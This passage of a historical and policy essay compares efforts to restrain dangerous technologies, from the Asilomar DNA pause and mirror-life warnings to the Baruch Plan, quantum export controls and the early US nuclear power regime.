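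### Precaution or self-protection?

Vermeer reports that many people consider the pause and the Asilomar meeting a success. Scientists stopped when they were unsure of the danger, agreed on precautions, and relaxed them as evidence came in. No epidemic followed, but this is weak evidence that the pause worked, since the experiments would probably have been harmless without it. A better argument for the pause is that it delayed only a limited set of experiments, for several months or in some cases until the guidelines appeared, at a time when nobody could rule out serious harm.

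Critics of Asilomar see it as an effort by scientists to keep control of their own work. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. The historian Susan Wright has argued that scientists narrowed the debate to laboratory safety, leaving out weapons and the alteration of human genes. In 1977 and 1978 Congress considered more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA, some of which would have extended the guidelines to companies. Many scientists lobbied against the bills, and none became law.

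A binding local law was feasible. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some recombinant DNA research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for several months. In February 1977 it passed an ordinance that applied to everyone in the city, including companies. Biotechnology firms moved there anyway, and Cambridge became one of the industry's main centres.

The critics are more convincing about 1977 than about 1974. The scientists who signed the 1974 letter were delaying their own experiments, and they drew public attention to a danger that Congress had barely noticed. By 1977 many of them thought the danger was small and feared that a law would be hard to repeal. Watson, for example, soon dismissed the fears he had helped to publicise. But because they succeeded in blocking a law, national rules covered only research the government paid for, and the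 new industry grew up outside them.

### The warning about mirror life

Biologists are now trying to halt research toward mirror life before anyone has completed it. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things mostly use only one. Mirror life would be an organism built entirely from the opposite forms. According to WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life*, nobody has reported a mirror organism that can reproduce, and existing life could not evolve into one.

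Until recently, public funders treated mirror cells as an attractive scientific challenge. In 2018, the National Science Foundation held a workshop to find ideas for synthetic biology, the design and construction of biological systems. According to DeMarco's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*, John Glass, who took part, recalls that none of the 80 or 90 specialists there thought mirror cells were a bad idea. The following year, the foundation awarded several million dollars to a group that wanted to make them. Public funders in China and Europe supported related work.

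Scientists had written about the possible danger of mirror microbes in 1992, but few followed it up. In 2010 the biologist George Church told a journalist that mirror microbes could not infect people, according to *Biological risk from the mirror world*, a forum post from December 2024. Most of the scientists who later investigated the risk were sceptical at first.

That month, more than 30 scientists from ten countries published a warning in *Science*, along with a technical report of about 300 pages. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* lists Church, Glass and others who had once hoped to create mirror life among the authors. The scientists argued that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise mirror bacteria, and that the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not affect them. Most existing antibiotics probably wouldn't work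 either. If mirror bacteria escaped and spread, it might be impossible to remove them. The scientists concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that they would be safe.

Much of this is extrapolation. Asimov Press points out that "may" and "possible" appear hundreds of times in the technical report. In *Danger in the mirror*, Tom Ireland (2026) reports that computer simulations support the concern about antibiotics but that the evidence on immune systems is less certain. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert he interviewed, wants laboratories to test the concern about immune systems in ways that would not help anyone build a mirror organism. Such tests could change the risk estimate, but researchers could not fully confirm how a mirror organism would spread without creating one.

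The proposal to halt work on mirror organisms has support from people who usually defend risky research. Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall have long backed gain-of-function research, which gives microbes new properties and can make them more dangerous. But in June 2026 they concluded that making mirror organisms failed their own test for acceptable experiments. Wain-Hobson, who discusses their article in *More tedium to call out*, criticizes their views on gain-of-function research but agrees with them on this.

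### What governments and funders have done

By late 2026 no country had reported a mirror organism, and no international treaty specifically prohibited making one. Most formal steps were warnings or conditions on funding.

Several American funders said they would not pay for work aimed at creating mirror life. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, took the milder step of adding mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. A statement signed at a 2025 conference marking fifty years since Asilomar opposed creating mirror life unless research convincingly showed it posed no severe risk. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board, which advises the Secretary-General, called for international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible.

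The United States went furthest. In July 2026 it banned federal funding for a broad category of dangerous gain-of-function research, and a footnote in the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) includes creating mirror organisms in this category. Scientists who discover that their federally funded work may fall into it must stop at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. Those who fail to recognise and report such work can lose their grants and be barred from federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The rules did not all take effect immediately. According to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the administration released the policy on 28 July, and agencies had 180 days from its issue to write their own guidance.

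This ban has much the same gap as the 1976 guidelines. A university that receives federal life sciences funding must report dangerous research paid for by others, but an organisation without such funding is only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight. If it doesn't, it may lose the chance of federal money later, which would not deter a company that doesn't want that money. The U.S. Government acknowledges in another footnote that stopping all American organisations would require a new statute.

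An older funding pause, on certain experiments with influenza and coronaviruses, lasted from 2014 until 2017, when the government adopted a new review process. A halt to mirror life research would be harder to end this way, because supporters of the halt want convincing evidence of safety, and the experiment that would settle the question is the one they want to prevent. The halt could therefore become permanent.

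RAND researchers argue that the halt must come before the first mirror organism exists, since containment might be impossible afterwards. Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarises their proposal that the United States start by working with China and other major scientific powers. They reject secrecy because many countries already have the materials and skills, and because rivals might assume that a secret programme was building a weapon. The possibility of mirror life is already public, unlike the fission results that physicists withheld in 1940, so cooperation requires each country to see what the others are doing.

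### Did any firm have a stake?

No company sells mirror organisms or depends on them. DeMarco says manufacturers might one day grow mirror bacteria to produce drugs, but this gives the industry only a speculative reason to object to a halt. Researchers have estimated that creating the bacteria would take ten to thirty years and about half a billion dollars, a poor investment for a firm that can make mirror molecules by other means.

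Companies have a stake in mirror molecules, which can last longer as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that more than 20 approved medicines contain at least one mirror-form amino acid. One of them, etelcalcetide, consists almost entirely of such amino acids and treats patients on dialysis. A ban on all mirror biology would therefore face established commercial interests, which a ban on mirror organisms so far has not.

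In the decision model, the lost benefit B is small for mirror organisms and the harm L could be enormous. Suppose B is 5, early control costs 10 and has a 30 percent chance of working, and L is 10,000, a hundred times its value in the model's first example. Acting early is then better when the chance of harm is above 5 / (5 + 3,000 − 10), or about one in 600. These numbers are also invented, but they illustrate why a government could accept a ban without thinking the catastrophe likely.

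It is hard to decide where to stop research that could lead to a mirror organism. Experts at a British government roundtable in January 2025, summarised in the UK Government's *Mirror life*, wanted to distinguish individual components from anything that can replicate itself. Some components are useful on their own but would also make an organism easier to build. Fady would prohibit at least one that other scientists want for making drugs, though he could accept it if nobody ever put it into a cell. According to RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories*, there is no established mechanism for deciding which research to restrict and which only to monitor. At a meeting reported in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1*, Gérard Escher, an adviser to the organisation, argued for clear, narrow red lines instead of a sweeping global framework.

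A halt can also fail when demand comes from outside industry. Some scientists opposed a moratorium on inheritable gene editing partly because the technique might one day prevent inherited disease. The American academies and the World Health Organization later recommended conditions for its use without calling outright for a moratorium.

### Maas's list of technologies left unbuilt

Matthijs Maas, a scholar of law and AI, thinks people underestimate how often societies hold back from promising technologies. His working list reportedly has about 160 candidate cases, some of which he describes in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). He kept the search deliberately broad, looking for publicly documented technologies that people had delayed, abandoned or never built, including some that observers at the time thought inevitable. He gives no rule in the essay for deciding which cases count.

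Maas separates several reasons why technologies are delayed or abandoned. The last column of the table gives an assessment of whether each of his examples involved a choice to avoid danger.

| Reason | Example | Restraint because of danger? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody saw the opportunity | The flying shuttle, invented in 1733 after thousands of years of weaving | No |
| Inventors thought it was illegal | Mechanised sawmills in England | No |
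| Customers preferred something else | Early electric cars | No |
| The government restricted it | Firearms in Tokugawa Japan | Perhaps, to protect the rulers |
| Officials fought among themselves | Delays in India's nuclear weapons programme | No |
| Earlier choices directed money elsewhere | Early neural networks | No |
| Costs and risks were too high | Nuclear-powered aircraft | Partly |
| Governments worried about risks or treaties | Some exotic systems for delivering nuclear weapons | Yes |

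One objection is that many of these technologies were unprofitable or did not work. This objection applies to some cases on the list. The United States put hundreds of millions of copper needles into orbit in 1963 to reflect radio signals, and the experiment worked, but communications satellites soon made the needles unnecessary. Maas attributes the end of Vietnam-era weather control to treaties, but the United States stopped seeding clouds over South-East Asia in 1972, five years before it signed the treaty against hostile weather modification.

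Maas accepts part of the objection. He says that governments sometimes dropped a technology because they thought it unworkable, too expensive or redundant, and that genuine concern about risks, treaties or public opinion seems to explain only a few cases. He also warns against assuming that a government would have built anything it thought feasible. His best evidence is nuclear weapons. He counts between 31 and 38 programmes that governments started or considered, most of which ended without a bomb. Nuclear weapons clearly worked, so those governments had other reasons to stop. Some had an ally to protect them or came under foreign pressure, so these cases are evidence that states can hold back, but not that fear of the technology was enough.

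He adds that a count of known cases may be too low, because unbuilt weapons leave few records and get little attention, while people remember the weapons that governments built. This is plausible, but ideas that people dropped because they were useless also go unrecorded, and no one knows which group is larger. The list can therefore show that restraint happens, but not how often it succeeds. Even if only one in ten of the 160 cases were a real choice to give up something that worked, that would be 16 cases.

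### One line of work or a whole technology

The 1974 signatories asked for a pause in two kinds of experiment and let the rest of genetic engineering continue. If they had asked biologists to stop joining DNA altogether, they would have halted the work that led to bacterial insulin, along with much harmless basic research. Many more scientists would have had a reason to refuse. The signatories would also have had to persuade people in medicine, farming and industry to give up uses that nobody had developed yet.

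A halt on a narrow line of research is easier partly because researchers and companies have alternatives. A chemist can make a mirror drug without a mirror bacterium, and a biologist can study natural cells instead. Many users of a general-purpose technology have no such alternative, and a halt on training large AI models, as some have proposed, would be closer to that case.

But a narrow halt lets the surrounding technology keep improving. Every advance in synthetic cells may make a mirror organism cheaper to build, which shortens the forbidden last step and lets more people take it. In 2026, researchers in Minnesota reported a synthetic cell, made of ordinary molecules, that could grow and divide for a few generations. A regulator could forbid earlier steps too, but those have more uses and more people rely on them. The Straits Times article suggests leaving useful molecules unrestricted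 and increasing scrutiny as researchers combine abilities that bring a self-replicating organism closer. That would keep the restriction away from most of the market, provided someone monitors privately funded laboratories as well as public ones.

Maas identifies three features that seem to have helped governments hold back: a long, uncertain path with nothing profitable along the way, a single institution in charge, and public dislike of the technology. Mirror organisms only partly fit the first feature, because the molecules developed along the way are already valuable. Recombinant DNA fitted it only briefly. Genentech announced bacterial insulin a little over four years after the 1974 letter, and by then people besides the scientists who had called for the pause had a stake in how it ended.

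## Can one state's control hold when others are free to build?

A country's laws can stop its own companies from building something, but they do not bind foreign governments. In June 1954 the Soviet Union began supplying electricity from a small reactor, two months before Congress let American companies own one. The 1946 Act cut off Britain, which had helped to build the wartime bombs, so Britain developed its own bomb and tested it in October 1952. A state that restricts a technology at home may fall behind unless it can deny its rivals something they need or get them to accept the same limits, both of which the United States tried in the 1940s.

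### Buying up the world's uranium

Every atomic programme needed uranium, and in 1944 most of the known high-grade ore was in a few places. That year the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust to buy uranium and thorium around the world. (A reactor can turn thorium into a form of uranium that works in a bomb.) General Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, chaired the Trust. According to the Nuclear Museum, in 1945 the Trust persuaded Belgium to grant it exclusive rights to the output of the Shinkolobwe mine in the Congo. Brazil and the Netherlands agreed to keep their uranium and thorium from the Soviet Union.

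In a secret letter of 3 December 1945, now public as *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman* (1945), Groves wrote that the Trust's countries controlled 97 percent of the output of the countries then producing uranium. The Nuclear Museum makes the broader claim that they controlled 97 percent of the world's uranium ore. The Trust countries' share was smaller for ore that nobody was mining yet. They had 60 percent of the large lower-grade deposits that companies could soon develop, all of it in South Africa, while Sweden had the rest. They had only 35 percent of the poorest large deposits, which might be worth mining in ten years or more if cost did not matter, and the other 65 percent was in Russia and Argentina.

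Groves conceded that the Trust could never control all the world's uranium and thorium. He thought Russian ore was far inferior and probably out of reach "unless costs of production are completely disregarded", but Stalin was prepared to disregard them.

The Soviet Union had very little uranium in 1945, and the shortage held back its first reactors. That year its search teams found more than 100 tonnes of uranium oxide in occupied Germany. Groves had assumed that an atomic project needed a working stock of at least 100 tons, so this one discovery was roughly enough to begin. Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet project, later said the discovery had saved about a year.

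More ore came from old mining districts that Groves did not mention in his letter. In November 1945 Czechoslovakia agreed to supply the Soviet Union from Jáchymov, the source of the ore in which Marie Curie discovered radium. Across the border in Saxony, in the Soviet zone of Germany, Soviet managers opened mines that used many conscripted workers and soon became the project's largest source of ore. Soviet geologists also developed low-grade deposits in Central Asia.

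Groves had measured the Trust's share of a market, but the Soviet Union needed only enough uranium for a few reactors, at any price. The Trust probably delayed the Soviet bomb by about a year at most, judging by Kurchatov's belief that the German uranium had saved him a year. The Trust's effect may have been smaller still, because Belgium might have refused to sell Congolese ore to Stalin anyway.

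### Forecasts of the Soviet bomb

The Trust's purchases were one reason Groves expected the American monopoly to last. From November 1945 he usually predicted that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of early attempts at nuclear agreement. He treated the purchases as a state secret, so few people could question his reasoning. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who led the government's wartime research, thought other countries could catch up within four years, but secrecy rules kept them from challenging Groves properly. The public also tended to believe him because he knew more secrets than anyone else.

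| Who | When | Forecast or belief | Compared with the test of August 1949 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | September 1944 | Other countries could catch up within four years | About a year too early |
| Groves | From November 1945 | About twenty years | About sixteen years too late |
| Some 60 percent of Americans polled | October 1947 | The Soviet Union was already making bombs in quantity | At least two years too early |
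| American intelligence | 1949 | Most likely mid-1953, and 1950 at the earliest | Nearly four years too late |

Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes an intelligence forecast that was only months old when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949.

Groves had underestimated Soviet industry as well as Soviet ore. He wrote in 1948 that comparing Soviet and American industry was "an oxcart-versus-automobile situation". But a poor country can afford one very expensive project if its government puts it first. Zaidi and Dafoe report a calculation by the researcher Carl Shulman that Soviet economic output in 1946 alone was about fourteen times the total cost of the Manhattan Project.

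### Espionage and independent ability

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. The first Soviet bomb was a close copy, because Soviet leaders wanted a design they knew would work.

Fuchs could not give the Soviet Union any plutonium, which was the expensive part of a bomb. The Soviets had to build their own reactors and chemical plants, using a great deal of prison labour, and started their first production reactor in June 1948. Meanwhile, their scientists designed a lighter and more powerful bomb of their own, which they tested in September 1951.

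That second bomb suggests roughly when the Soviets could have succeeded without Fuchs. David Holloway, a leading historian of the Soviet project, estimated that the country could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. If he is right, espionage saved the Soviets two or three years, and perfect security would have extended the American monopoly from four years to six or seven, still far short of the twenty Groves had predicted.

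The estimate is rough because, besides a design, the stolen information showed Soviet officials which methods had worked, and they could use it to check what their own scientists told them. They had also obtained some of this information lawfully from the Smyth Report, the American government's public account of the project.

### The Acheson-Lilienthal plan

In January 1946 the United Nations set up a commission to study the control of atomic energy. To prepare an American proposal, the State Department formed a committee under Dean Acheson, its second-ranking official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power authority. Robert Oppenheimer, the committee's only adviser with deep knowledge of the bomb, did much of the drafting. The committee finished in March.

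Oppenheimer and his colleagues did not think inspection would be enough if governments could run their own uranium plants, because inspectors would have to work out whether any government was secretly diverting material to bombs. If only an international body could run such plants, the discovery of any other plant would prove a violation.

They therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines, refineries and plants for making fissionable material. It would do its own research, including on weapons, to stay ahead of anyone trying to cheat. Governments would have lost roughly what the 1946 Act took from American companies, though they could still have run power stations and laboratories under licence from the Authority.

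The planners also wanted to spread the Authority's plants among several countries in a "strategic balance", so that if the Authority collapsed, a government that seized the plants on its own soil would not gain a decisive lead. The United States would hand over its plants and materials in stages, and would continue its own work until the Authority existed. The report did not make clear whether the Authority would keep or destroy the existing American bombs.

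The plan relied heavily on denaturing, or mixing nuclear fuel with another isotope so that it would run a reactor but not make a bomb. The planners admitted that a country could remove the added isotope with great effort. Other scientists and Groves soon criticised the idea, and it has not worked as its supporters hoped. Without denaturing, an ordinary power station could supply bomb material, which made the line between the Authority's dangerous work and everyone else's safe work much less clear.

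### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan at the United Nations. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's work and made several changes to the plan. He presented his version on 14 June 1946, telling the delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead", a line quoted in the Carnegie Endowment's *The Quick and the Dead* (2005). Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, made a counter-proposal five days later.

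| | Acheson-Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines and refineries | The Authority owns them | Private firms run them under the Authority's supervision | No international owner |
| Plants that could supply bombs | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority owns or manages them | No international owner |
| What happens early | Governments set up the Authority while American work continues | A survey of uranium, including Soviet deposits | All countries renounce atomic weapons |
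| American bombs | Transfer in stages, final use unclear | The United States gives them up late in the process | Destruction within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Violations | Other countries get warning and have plants of their own | Swift punishment, with no veto in the Security Council | Each country punishes its own offenders, and the veto remains |

The order of the steps mattered most. Henry Wallace, the American Secretary of Commerce, pointed out that the Soviet Union could bargain only with two pieces of information the Americans lacked, how far its scientists had got and how much uranium it had. Under Baruch's plan it would have had to disclose its uranium early, while the United States still had its bombs and could abandon the process. Gromyko's plan had the opposite fault, requiring the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could reliably check whether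 the Soviet Union was making some.

Baruch put most of his effort into abolishing the veto, which let any of the five permanent members of the Security Council block its decisions. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought this was a mistake. If a great power broke the treaty, the other countries could respond as they liked, even by going to war, regardless of the Security Council's rules. But Baruch had told the public so often that abolishing the veto was essential that he had little room to compromise.

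In December 1946, ten members of the UN commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Since the plan could not work without the Soviet Union, the abstentions amounted to a veto. According to the forum post *You Need to Know About the Baruch Plan*, the talks dragged on until the Soviet test of 1949, and the United Nations dissolved the commission in 1952.

### Why the agreement failed

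Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks failed for so many reasons that removing one or two would not have saved them. They emphasise two obstacles that would face almost any agreement of this kind. The parties have to disarm or open up in stages, and each stage favours one side. Inspections thorough enough to reassure one country can also expose the other's defences. American officials would have needed wide access to Soviet territory to be sure nobody was building a bomb there, and Soviet leaders saw such access as a threat in itself.

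Boudreaux and colleagues emphasise fairness in a 2025 RAND report that Hatz reviews. They conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and that rivals cannot be expected to accept a scheme that locks in one country's lead.

Both explanations fit the order of steps in Baruch's plan, but they differ on whether a better offer could have worked. If unfairness was the main problem, the United States might have succeeded by giving up more at the start. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt it, citing historians who think Stalin had committed himself to a Soviet bomb after Hiroshima and would not have accepted foreign inspectors. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb. This evidence makes their explanation more convincing, although they acknowledge that historians know much less about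 Soviet decisions than about American ones.

Some historians go further and argue that the Baruch Plan was never meant to succeed. Zaidi and Dafoe cite Shane Maddock for the view that Baruch designed it as propaganda. This is more accurate about Baruch and his advisers, who preferred no agreement to one that required real concessions, than about Oppenheimer's group, who seem to have believed that their original plan could work. By the middle of 1946 the Truman administration had lost hope and was continuing the talks mainly so that it could blame the Soviet Union. Soviet negotiators also wanted propaganda, along with any information they could get about the American programme.

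American atomic scientists, the people most committed to an international agreement, spent much of 1946 campaigning for civilian control at home. The historian Barton Bernstein, whom Zaidi and Dafoe quote, says they gave far more thought to that campaign than to the plans for international control.

The talks did not slow either side. The United States had about seven bombs at the end of 1946 and more than a hundred in 1949, and the Soviet project continued throughout.

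A narrower agreement did better two decades later. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, while the five recognised nuclear powers kept theirs. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only when the United States and the Soviet Union were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian of the International Atomic Energy Agency, writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that states adopted the controls they were willing to accept, not the most foolproof ones.

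### Export controls on quantum computers

The controls on quantum computers are a recent attempt to block rivals while an industry is still forming. Companies sell few of these machines, and none can yet break the encryption in everyday use. Governments usually agree on lists of sensitive exports through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that decides by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block additions. Several governments instead wrote nearly identical quantum controls into their own laws. Spain did so in 2023, and France, Britain, Canada and others followed in 2024. The United States added its controls in September 2024.

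The American rule rewards other governments for adopting equivalent controls, because exporters do not need an individual licence to ship to most countries that have them. The rule also covers the know-how for building quantum computers and some components, such as the powerful refrigerators that keep quantum chips close to absolute zero. American laboratories employ many foreign researchers, so the government made broad exceptions for sharing know-how with them.

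Whether a quantum computer needs a licence depends on how many working qubits it has and how often a basic operation on two of them goes wrong.

| Working physical qubits | Controlled if the average two-qubit error is at or below |
|---|---|
| 34–99 | 0.01% |
| 100–199 | 0.1% |
| 200–349 | 0.2% |
| 350–499 | 0.3% |
| 500–699 | 0.4% |
| 700–1,099 | 0.5% |
| 1,100–1,999 | 0.6% |
| 2,000 or more | Any error rate |

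A machine with an error rate of 0.01 percent makes about one mistake in 10,000 operations, while one with a rate of 0.5 percent makes one in 200. More accurate machines can run much longer calculations, so the controls start at a smaller size for such machines.

New Scientist reported in July 2024 that governments would not disclose the scientific reasons for these limits. The minimum of 34 qubits may reflect what an ordinary computer can simulate. An exact simulation of *n* qubits generally has to store 2ⁿ complex numbers. For 34 qubits that is about 17 billion numbers, or 275 gigabytes at 16 bytes each. A large server can hold that much, but each additional qubit doubles the memory needed.

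The steps in the table produce odd results for computers near a threshold. In November 2025 the company Quantinuum announced Helios, a computer with 98 qubits and an error rate of about 0.08 percent. On those figures it falls outside the controls, which cover a machine with fewer than 100 qubits only if its error rate is 0.01 percent or lower. With two more qubits and the same error rate, it would need a licence.

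The limits also cover machines far smaller than anyone expects to pose the main danger. Google's researchers estimated in 2026 that breaking a common form of encryption would take nearly 500,000 physical qubits, about 250 times the number at which controls apply to every machine. Governments have therefore acted well before the harm is possible, and young companies that already have few customers lose sales as a result.

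The group of countries applying the controls has grown since 2024. In November 2025 the European Union added quantum computers to its common export control list, which applies in all 27 member states. But China, the competitor that most concerns these governments, builds its own machines. In March 2025 Chinese physicists published results from a 105-qubit processor. Google had announced a chip with the same number of qubits and a broadly similar error rate three months earlier. Chinese companies have also begun to make their own refrigerators for cooling such processors.

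There is no good estimate yet of how much the quantum controls have delayed other countries. They probably delay countries that would have to import a whole machine more than they delay China, which needs only to replace the parts it can no longer buy. Even a country that can't import a machine may be able to use one, because many companies rent out time on their quantum computers over the internet, and the 2024 controls were written mainly for shipments of equipment and transfers of know-how.

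## What does early state control cost, and how does it end?

By 1953 many American officials feared that other countries would overtake the United States in atomic power. In 1954 Congress ended the strictest part of the monopoly it had created in 1946, though the government kept other parts for much longer.

### The Act of 1954

The country did not urgently need the electricity. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), an official history, attributes the change mainly to fear of falling behind Britain and, worse, the Soviet Union. Thomas Murray, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, warned in 1953 that energy-hungry countries might side with the Soviet Union if it won the "nuclear power race". President Eisenhower also wanted to show that atomic energy had peaceful uses, and to share materials and information with friendly countries. According to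 *Atomic Energy Acts* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld), the Soviet thermonuclear test of August 1953 made extreme secrecy obsolete and allies more valuable.

Industry wanted information most of all. At congressional hearings in 1953, company representatives said they could make no progress on reactors unless the government relaxed its limits on technical data. Manufacturers of reactor parts also hoped to sell abroad, where some countries needed new energy sources sooner than the United States did. Republicans on Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the Commission, had been drafting amendments since 1950, but the Commission did not support them until Eisenhower took office. Many Democrats thought only the government should run nuclear plants.

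Eisenhower signed the new Act on 30 August 1954. A company could now own a reactor if the Commission licensed it, and could see much of the data it needed. The government still owned the fuel, so a utility had to borrow uranium for its reactor.

### Why permission was not enough

Private reactors were now legal but unlikely to make money. They were certain to cost more to build and run than power stations burning coal or oil. Engineers had generated electricity in government reactors, but they did not know which design was best or how well steel and other materials would last inside a reactor. Francis McCune, who ran General Electric's atomic business, told Congress in 1954 that accidents were possible no matter how careful the industry was.

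The Commission therefore offered help in January 1955. It would research power reactors in its own laboratories, pay companies fixed sums for more research, and lend them fuel free of charge for seven years. The companies had to pay for construction and the other running costs. By August, five utilities or groups of utilities had announced plans for nuclear plants, and three of them had applied for this help.

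The Commission was pleasantly surprised, but the Joint Committee's Democratic majority thought five was too few. In 1956 two of its members, Chet Holifield and Albert Gore, introduced a bill requiring the government to build six pilot plants, each with a different design. Congress narrowly rejected it.

Accidents remained the hardest problem. *Nuclear Power* reports that utilities held back because they feared the financial consequences of an accident, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Operators had to buy the available private insurance, then about $60 million, and the government would pay up to $500 million more. Operators' liability was capped at that total. A government study that year estimated that the worst accident it considered would cause $7 billion in property damage, more than twelve times the cap. The Act guaranteed victims some compensation but moved much of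 the risk from the industry to taxpayers and people living near the plants.

Even then, utilities ordered few reactors until the manufacturers took on more of the risk. From 1963 General Electric, and later Westinghouse, sold complete power stations at fixed prices and lost heavily on them. In 1964 Congress let companies own reactor fuel, and later required them to buy it instead of leasing it. Government plants continued to enrich the uranium.

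The monopoly had made some of this help necessary, because utilities had spent eight years without access to the data or any chance to gain experience. But utilities would have needed help anyway to build an expensive and possibly dangerous machine when they could already make electricity more cheaply by other means.

### One agency with too many jobs

By the 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission made nuclear weapons, promoted nuclear power and decided whether private reactors were safe. Walker and Wellock think these jobs were incompatible in one agency, and another official history, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes a "statutory conflict of interest". In 1955 Willard Libby, a commissioner, feared that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

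The licensing procedure favoured construction. A company could start building before it had answered every safety question, as long as the Commission had "reasonable assurance" that the reactor would be safe. It then needed a second licence to operate the reactor. This two-step process gave engineers time to learn about a new technology, but it also meant that the Commission made its final decision after the company had spent most of the money, when changes were expensive.

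In 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build an experimental breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it uses, on Lake Erie near Detroit. The Commission's panel of outside safety experts doubted there was enough evidence to call the reactor safe at that site, but the Commission issued a construction permit anyway. Murray, who disagreed with his colleagues, told Congress about the experts' doubts, and the Commission resisted releasing the panel's report. Congress responded by adding a section to the Price-Anderson Act that made the panel's reports public and required hearings on reactor applications. The reactor partly melted in 1966, though it released little radiation.

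Legislators had known even less during the war, when most members of Congress voted for the Manhattan Project's money without knowing what it was for. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who was investigating military spending, asked about the huge plant at Hanford, and the Secretary of War persuaded him to drop the matter. Secrecy had a clear purpose in wartime, but by 1956 the Commission was withholding a safety assessment of a commercial power station.

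Outsiders also found it hard to challenge the Commission. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* (2019) describes how Daniel Ford, later the director of the Union of Concerned Scientists, tried to get a public hearing on a reactor near Boston. He wrote to local newspapers about the deadline for requesting one, but the only article that appeared did not mention it. Fenton's *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (2023) says that people who challenged a licence on safety grounds could not see Commission files that might have supported them, and that the National Science Foundation called the procedure a charade in 1973.

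Ford and his colleagues then questioned whether emergency cooling systems would stop a reactor from melting if it lost its water. The Commission held hearings from January 1972 to July 1973, and some engineers from its own laboratories testified that they shared these doubts. Their criticism might have improved the rules sooner if the Commission had published it earlier.

On 11 October 1974 President Ford signed the law that abolished the Commission. Its two successors started on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over research, promotion and weapons. The latter became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977. Distrust of the Commission was one reason for the change. After the 1973 oil crisis, Congress also wanted to combine research on all forms of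 energy in one agency.

### What secrecy orders did to inventors

The best measurements of the harm done by secrecy come from patents outside the atomic programme. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied the roughly 11,200 patent applications, about one in 25, that the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep secret during the Second World War. They covered subjects such as radar and synthetic rubber. The office lifted almost all the orders on 30 November 1945. Gross excluded Manhattan Project patents, which mostly stayed secret.

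For each filing year, he measured the gap between secret patents and open patents in the same class, then checked whether that gap changed as the period of secrecy got shorter. That period fell from as long as five years for inventions filed in 1940 to a few months for those filed in 1945. Comparing all secret inventions with all open ones would not have isolated the effect of secrecy, because officials had picked the more important inventions to keep secret. Later patents cited the secret ones more than one and a half times as often as typical patents of the same kind and year.

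It did change for firms without government research contracts. By this measure, a secret invention filed in 1945 was nearly 15 percent more likely to receive at least one later citation than one filed in 1940. Gross found no such pattern for inventions that officials had reviewed but left open, which suggests that secrecy caused the difference. He also found none for government contractors, who could sometimes get permission to share their inventions. The effect was strongest in patents filed three or four years after the original and then faded. Secrecy delayed the next round of inventions, but engineers did not permanently forget the ideas.

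Gross also compared patenting before and after the war among firms that had patented before 1940 and had received at least one order. The table shows the estimated change, in percentage points, in the chance that a firm patented in an affected field if officials had made all of its wartime applications in that field secret instead of none.

| Firms | 1946–50 | 1951–55 | 1956–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
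| All | −27 | −30 | −25 |
| Without government research contracts | −40 | −38 | −26 |
| Fewer than 20 patents before 1940 | −67 | −65 | −40 |
| With government research contracts | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |

The firms may have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. Gross thinks they more likely did less research in those fields, because small firms reacted more strongly even though large firms would find it easier to rely on trade secrets. He also points out that secrecy can help an established company by holding back its rivals.

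To study commercial use, he searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for 572 new technical terms from wartime chemical patents. About a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in each catalogue. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946, but by 1949 the difference had disappeared. The evidence covers only one company, and customers may have bought similar products elsewhere.

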